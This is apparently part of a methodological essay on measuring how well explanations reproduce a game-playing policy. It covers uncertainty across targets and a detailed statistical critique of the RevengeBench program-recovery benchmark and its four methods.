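$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\Big(\tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{R} + s^2\Big)}$$

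With five targets, one run each, $\tau = 3$ points, $\omega = 2$ and $s = 1.3$, the standard error of the average lead is 1.7 points. Ten times as many episodes would lower it to 1.6, five runs per target to 1.5, and ten targets instead of five to 1.2. With only five targets, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so an average lead of 3 points would have an interval from about −1.8 to 7.8.

Targets that play the same game may resemble one another, just as states from the same episode do. Twenty targets from one game are therefore weak evidence about other games.

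Kingston and colleagues met this limit even with 1.2 million decisions. The average distances of the three models' beliefs differed by only 0.04, while the best model's distance ranged from 0.14 against one opponent in Kuhn poker to 0.65 in the bidding game Goofspiel, so they did not rank the models by average distance. Their ten seeds per combination gave very narrow intervals, but at the main setting the seeds changed only the deal, and the intervals could not predict the effect of changing the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's answers. When they raised it from 0 to 0.2, the number of combinations in which a model's action never responded to the state fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50.

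### Reporting each source separately

The table below shows how a tester might report X and Y for one target, using invented figures. The first row is the worked example, and the second covers the last two states of each episode in the first row. Rescaled scores are in brackets.

| Source of states | States / episodes | Floor | X | Y | X − Y (95% interval) | Failures, X / Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
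| Target's own play (primary) | 2,000 / 100 | 70% | 80% (0.33) | 77% (0.23) | +3.0 (0.5 to 5.5) | 0 / 12 |
| Its last two states per game | 200 / 100 | 50% | 62% (0.24) | 74% (0.48) | −12.0 (−18.9 to −5.1) | 0 / 1 |
| Random actions | 2,000 / 100 | 40% | 61% (0.35) | 66% (0.43) | −5.0 (−8.4 to −1.6) | 0 / 9 |

X wins by the primary measure, but Y predicts the end of the game much better and does better in random positions. Averaging the first and third rows would give Y a one-point lead, which doesn't describe the result for either source. Pooling across opponents causes a similar problem in Huynh's results. The Coup advisor's challenges had an F1 score of 0.56 against mostly aggressive players and 0.28 against mostly honest ones, so the pooled score of 0.42 doesn't describe its performance against either group.

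The intervals in the table reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of episodes, for this target and these two explanations. A study with several targets needs a table for each, plus the average lead with an interval computed across targets. When a study compares many methods, some differences will look clear by chance. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would still exclude zero. The tester can avoid most of these false differences by naming the few comparisons that matter before running anything.

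## The protocol applied to a published benchmark, RevengeBench

Rahmani and colleagues published RevengeBench in June 2026. It contains 75 hidden programs, 15 for each of five games, and language models have to rebuild each program from the way it plays. In BattleSnake, a program steers a snake on a grid. In RoboCode it drives a tank, in RobotRumble it commands a squad of robots, and in Halite it may give orders to hundreds of map cells at once. The fifth game is poker.

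RevengeBench's targets are programs of 29 to 443 lines, not neural networks. Language models wrote them for CodeClash, a series of programming tournaments. The programs have no activations, so RevengeBench can't compare linear probes or sparse autoencoders. It can compare black-box methods, because each target is a fixed policy, each explanation is a program that runs as a policy, and the score measures how closely the two agree. But a policy written as code is probably easier to recover as code than a policy that a network learned, so a method that scores best here may not score best on networks.

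### Five rounds of watching and rewriting

The language model, or *learner*, starts from a simple working program and revises it over five rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The target plays 20 games against opponents drawn from 39 other programs.
2. The software runs the learner's current program on the states of those games and lists every state where it disagrees with the target.
3. The learner reads the games and the list, then edits its program, using at most 30 commands.

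In the *passive* condition, the learner only watches. In the *active* condition, it may also write up to five *probe opponents* per round, which are programs that play against the target to draw out informative behaviour (they are unrelated to linear probes). The learner can't directly set up the state it wants to test, so it has to steer the game there. For BattleSnake, GPT-5 wrote a probe opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that games would last longer and reach more varied states. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that did nothing.

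The score is the mean *action distance* $D$ between the rebuilt program and the target over the states of held-out games. It equals one minus the fidelity. Each game has its own distance measure, always between 0 and 1.

| Game | Distance between two actions |
|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0 for the same direction, 1 for any other |
| Halite | Share of commanded cells with different commands |
| Poker | 1 if only one program folds, otherwise the difference in bet size on a logarithmic scale |
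| RoboCode | Average difference over five controls, each as a share of its range |
| RobotRumble | For each robot, 0 for the same action, 0.5 for the right type in the wrong direction, 1 otherwise, then averaged |

For a poker player with 1,000 chips, raises of 90 and 100 are 0.015 apart, a raise of 100 and a call are 0.67 apart, and a fold is at distance 1 from both.

The main result is the percentage by which the learner reduces the starter program's distance. Across twelve language models, it ranges from 33.8% for GPT-oss-120b to 71.9% for GPT-5.

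These shares look less impressive in RoboCode when compared with a baseline that involves no learning. For each target, Rahmani and colleagues drew five random programs from the pool and kept the closest, which gave an average distance of 0.10 in RoboCode. Three of the four models in their method comparison had distances of 0.16 or more in this game, whichever method they used. Only GPT-5 beat the baseline, with 0.08, and only when it saw the games themselves. The paper's statement that all models substantially outperform this baseline holds for the average over the five games, where the baseline is 0.35, but not for RoboCode. A learner can't copy programs from the pool, but a distance of 0.17 still doesn't show that it has understood its particular target.

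### Four methods and their results

Besides the active and passive conditions, Rahmani and colleagues tested two methods adapted from earlier work. In the *description-only* method, GPT-5.4-mini turns a sample of mismatches into a written report each round, and the learner sees only the reports. The idea comes from *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model writes programs to beat a set of opponents. The summaries in that paper described the opponents' source code, so they could include rules that observed play might never reveal.

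*Bayesian program inference* is adapted from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025). There, a language model writes many candidate programs, and the prediction combines the likeliest ones, weighted by their probability given the observed behaviour. RevengeBench's version generates five candidates and keeps the one with the highest value of $-10D - 0.01c$, where $c$ is the program's length in hundreds of lines. A hundred extra lines lower this value only as much as a 0.001 increase in the distance $D$, so the preference for short programs hardly matters. Because of these changes, a poor result for either method is weak evidence against the original.

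The table gives action distances, so lower is better.

| Model | Games | Probe opponents | Watching only | Descriptions | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | all five | **0.15** | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | Halite | 0.31 | 0.37 | **0.20** | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | all five | **0.23** | **0.23** | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Halite | 0.21 | 0.24 | **0.20** | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | all five | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 (without poker) | no valid code |
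| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Halite | 0.44 | 0.52 | **0.20** | no valid code |
| Gemma 4 31B | all five | 0.23 | **0.22** | 0.34 (without poker) | no valid code |
| Gemma 4 31B | Halite | 0.36 | 0.30 | **0.29** | no valid code |

The order also changes in other games. In RobotRumble, GPT-5.4-mini did best with Bayesian inference, at a distance of 0.25, compared with 0.38 with probe opponents and 0.84 with descriptions. In BattleSnake, probe opponents raised its distance from 0.21 to 0.32, the largest change they made for any model in any game.

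Rahmani and colleagues write that probe opponents helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game. Their table shows a larger distance with probe opponents in five of the 20, so the probes helped in at most 15. The average gain was only 0.013.

Probe opponents and descriptions appear to tie for DeepSeek only because one result is missing. DeepSeek produced no valid poker program from descriptions, so the descriptions average covers four games and the probe average covers five. On the four games that both methods completed, descriptions do better, with an average distance of 0.20 against about 0.25. If the failed game counts as a distance of 1, the benchmark's own value for an invalid action, the descriptions average rises to 0.36 and is clearly worse. Descriptions can therefore tie, win or lose depending on how the missing game is scored, and the tester should have written down that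 rule beforehand.

### Similar test states, but not identical ones

The target always plays the test games, and the software records what the rebuilt program would do in each state. A method's mistakes therefore cannot change the test, but the states are still not the same for every method.

In Rahmani and colleagues' reliability study, Gemma 4 31B attempted every target five times. For a given target and round, a fixed seed chose the same 20 opponents in every run. The games were new each time, with different maps in Halite and food in different places in BattleSnake. The method comparison also used 20 opponents per round, probably the same ones. If so, each method's states came from the same source, but the methods did not share one list of states.

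This probably did little harm in Halite. The distance had a standard deviation of 0.115 across the 20 games of a round, so chance in the games can move a round's average by about $0.115/\sqrt{20} = 0.026$. The averages of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.206. Since variances add, the games account for at most 2% of the variance between runs, and most of the rest must come from the learner writing a different program each time. In poker the games could account for up to about half of the variance, so a frozen list would help more there. It would also be easy to make, because anyone with the rebuilt programs can run them all on one list without calling a language model again.

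Although the held-out games are new, most of their opponents have appeared before. Each round uses 20 of the 39 possible opponents. If the draws are independent, about 94% of the opponents in the fifth round have already appeared in an earlier one. The test therefore mainly measures how well a rebuilt program predicts the target against familiar opponents.

### What the target's own play leaves out

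Rahmani and colleagues had two good reasons for choosing target play. It compares both programs in the same situation, and it prevents a rebuilt program from scoring well by steering into states where the right action is obvious. However, *CodeClash* (2025) reports that the best language models lost every round against expert human programmers, so the states represent only play below expert level.

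Target play may also put the active condition at a disadvantage. A learner that only watches sees games against opponents from the pool, and the test consists of more such games. A learner with probe opponents spends part of its effort on states that the pool opponents may never bring about. If it discovers that a snake turns left when trapped in a corner, but the pool opponents seldom trap the snake, the discovery barely affects the score. The small average gain could mean that the learner learns little from probe opponents, or that it learns things the test doesn't cover.

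Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that rare states, or states an adversary deliberately creates, may matter more than their frequency suggests. They also note that different programs can behave almost identically in a limited number of games, so a low distance doesn't show that the learner found the real rules. Their targets never adapt, hide their strategy or react to being probed, as a real opponent might.

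### The best of several rounds

RevengeBench reports the lowest distance that the learner reached in any round. For between 16% and 55% of targets, depending on the model, the learner's last program had a larger distance than one from an earlier round.

A side experiment with GPT-5 shows how much this choice can matter. It compared three ways of handling the learner's record of earlier steps, with six BattleSnake runs for each. The first kept the full record, the second replaced all but the latest three observations with short summaries, and the third replaced all but the latest one.

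| Earlier steps | Distance in the last round | Lowest distance in any round |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | **0.320** | 0.280 |
| Keep the latest three | 0.371 | **0.272** |
| Keep the latest one | 0.456 | 0.275 |

Keeping everything ranks first when we compare last rounds, but last when we compare best rounds. With six runs and standard deviations around 0.25, none of these differences means much, but the two measures can rank the same runs differently.

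Choosing the best round also rewards luck. If a learner submitted five equally good programs, their scores would still differ by chance in the test games, and the lowest would be about 1.16 standard errors below their average. Given the spread between games that Rahmani and colleagues report, that is roughly 0.025, twice the average gain from probe opponents. Results for probe opponents, watching and descriptions are all the best of five rounds, so the effect of luck should largely cancel out when they are compared with each other. Bayesian inference submits only one program, so its result doesn't get this advantage.

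The fix is to select the program on one set of games and score it on another. A learner could keep the program that did best on the games the learner had already seen, and the tester would report that program's distance on the frozen list.

### Was the budget fair to Bayesian inference?

Rahmani and colleagues gave Bayesian inference five separate editing sessions to match the computing budget of the five rounds. But it used only one round of 20 games, while the other methods used five rounds and 100 games. Each session also worked from a random resample of the 20 games. If each resample drew 20 games with repeats allowed, it would contain only about 13 distinct games. The sessions were also independent, so mistakes in one could not inform another.

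For GPT-5, the difference of 0.08 between Bayesian inference and probe opponents therefore reflects any flaw in Bayesian inference itself, but also the fact that it had less evidence, no feedback and no choice of round. A better comparison would let the learner watch 100 games before its five sessions. The scores of the iterative methods after one round would also help, when they too have seen only 20 games.

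DeepSeek and Gemma submitted no valid code under Bayesian inference, and Rahmani and colleagues mention the single-round editing budget. The budget is a plausible cause for DeepSeek, one of a group of models that used up their 30 steps in 68% to 74% of rounds in the main experiment. It is a less plausible cause for Gemma, which almost never ran out of steps. Gemma used more steps for writing code than for any other kind of action and very few for running it, so its programs may have failed because it hardly tested them. Whatever the cause, it is correct to leave these runs unscored, as in the table above.

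Probe opponents gave the active learner a smaller advantage in evidence, with at most 25 opponents added to the 100 in the regular games. The active learner may therefore gain from having more data rather than from choosing it. Giving the passive learner 25 extra opponents from the pool would separate the two effects.

The software around the learner matters more than most of these differences. With GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, replacing the main experiment's simple agent program with OpenAI's Codex lowered the mean distance from 0.15 to 0.12, and high effort lowered it further to 0.08. Comparisons of methods should therefore hold both the agent program and the reasoning effort constant, as the main comparison did with the agent program.

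### What the reliability figures allow one to rank

Rahmani and colleagues used Gemma's five runs per target to compute an *intraclass correlation* for each game. This statistic compares the variation between targets with the variation between runs. A value near 1 means the same targets are hard in every run, and a value near 0 means the order of difficulty changes from run to run.

They conclude that single runs are enough to rank models in poker and BattleSnake, while the other three games need averages over several runs. But the correlation describes how well the benchmark ranks *targets*. Two methods that face the same 15 targets share their difficulty, so what matters for ranking the methods is how much the scores vary between runs. If both methods vary as Gemma did, chance alone will usually keep the difference between their averages below

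$$1.96 \times \sigma_{\text{run}} \times \sqrt{2/15}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs on one target.

| Game | Intraclass correlation | Spread between runs | Spread between targets | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.85 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.02 |
| BattleSnake | 0.81 | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.07 |
| RoboCode | 0.41 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| RobotRumble | 0.19 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 0.13 |
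| Halite | 0.07 | 0.206 | 0.104 | 0.15 |

RoboCode is better for ranking methods than its low correlation suggests. The correlation is low largely because the targets are about equally hard. The scores themselves are stable, unlike those in Halite. GPT-5's distances on RoboCode were 0.08 with the games and 0.16 with descriptions, a difference well above the 0.03 needed to tell the two apart.

For the average over all five games, two methods must differ by about 0.04 to be ranked. GPT-5's results with probe opponents, watching and descriptions (0.15, 0.16 and 0.17) are too close to rank, and only Bayesian inference is clearly behind. DeepSeek's gain of 0.052 from probe opponents is just above the threshold. These thresholds are rough, because they rely on one model's spread in the last round, while the published scores come from the best round. They also apply only to these 75 programs. A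 claim about other programs would have to account for how much a method's lead varies between targets.

In Halite, descriptions led by 0.24 with DeepSeek, which is more than noise would explain, and by 0.11 with GPT-5, which is within the noise. Descriptions also came first for all four models, which would happen by chance about once in 144 times if the methods were equally good. A search for patterns across five games would find one by chance more often than that, and the other two leads are only 0.01, but the result is still worth replicating. Descriptions may have led because a Halite log lists commands for hundreds of cells, and a short report is easier to turn into rules.

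Which targets are hard also depends on the model. The intraclass correlation across the twelve models is 0.58 in poker, 0.32 in BattleSnake and at most 0.20 elsewhere, so a RoboCode program that is hard for one model to recover may not be hard for the others.

### The counter-strategy tournament

Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether a recovered program helps someone beat the target. Five language models each wrote a counter-strategy and revised it over five rounds of 30 games. They worked with either the rules of the game alone (*blind*), the recovered program (*recovered*), or the target's real source code (*oracle*). The test left out poker and used the five best-recovered targets in each of the other games.

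For every model, the average win rate was highest with the real code and lowest with no code. An imperfect rebuilt program can therefore be useful, at least for targets that the learner recovered well. However, the test has no condition with an unrelated program's code. A working program in the right language may help a weak programmer whether or not it resembles the opponent, so this control would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the target.

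Rahmani and colleagues also report that weaker challengers gain more from recovered code, with correlations of −0.43 to −0.66 between the blind win rate and the gain. Part of this correlation comes from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the win rate with the code minus the blind win rate, so an unlucky blind result lowers the blind win rate and raises the gain. This produces a negative correlation even if the code helps every challenger equally. Running the blind condition twice, with one set of runs for the blind win rate and the other for calculating the gain, would remove this effect.

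The number of tournaments is also unclear. The paper gives 540 in one place and 720 in another, but five models, three conditions, 20 targets and three repetitions would make 900. Because the tournaments used only programs from the main pipeline, they can't show which of the four methods produces the most useful explanation.

### A proposed run on random-action states

The following experiment is a proposal. It would test whether the ranking of the four methods depends on the use of target play:

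1. Collect the last program that each method produced for each target.
2. Let a random player take the target's place against opponents from the pool. On every turn, ask the target and all the rebuilt programs for their actions, but carry out the random one.
3. Record 100 games per target with published seeds, and keep 20 states from each.
4. Make a second list of the same size from the target's own play, with the same opponents.
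5. Score every program on both lists, count missing programs as a distance of 1, and include the closest of five random pool programs as a floor.

The random player needs different settings in each game. A random snake soon hits a wall, so it should choose only among moves that don't kill it at once. A random poker player shouldn't fold so often that most hands end immediately. In RoboCode, a tank given new random controls every turn would jitter in place, so the player should keep the same controls for several turns. Some targets also remember earlier turns, so they have to receive each game from its beginning. The tester should report separately any targets that assume the game carried out their last command.

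The main comparison, named in advance, would be between probe opponents and watching only. If probe opponents have a clearly larger lead on the random-action list than on the other list, the published test understates their benefit. If their lead is equally small on both lists, they probably add little for these models. In Halite, one run per target is too few to detect differences below 0.15, but five runs would lower that threshold to about 0.07. Four more runs on all 75 targets would cost about $18 per method with Gemma, at the reported $0.06 per run, and $300 to $900 with GPT-5.
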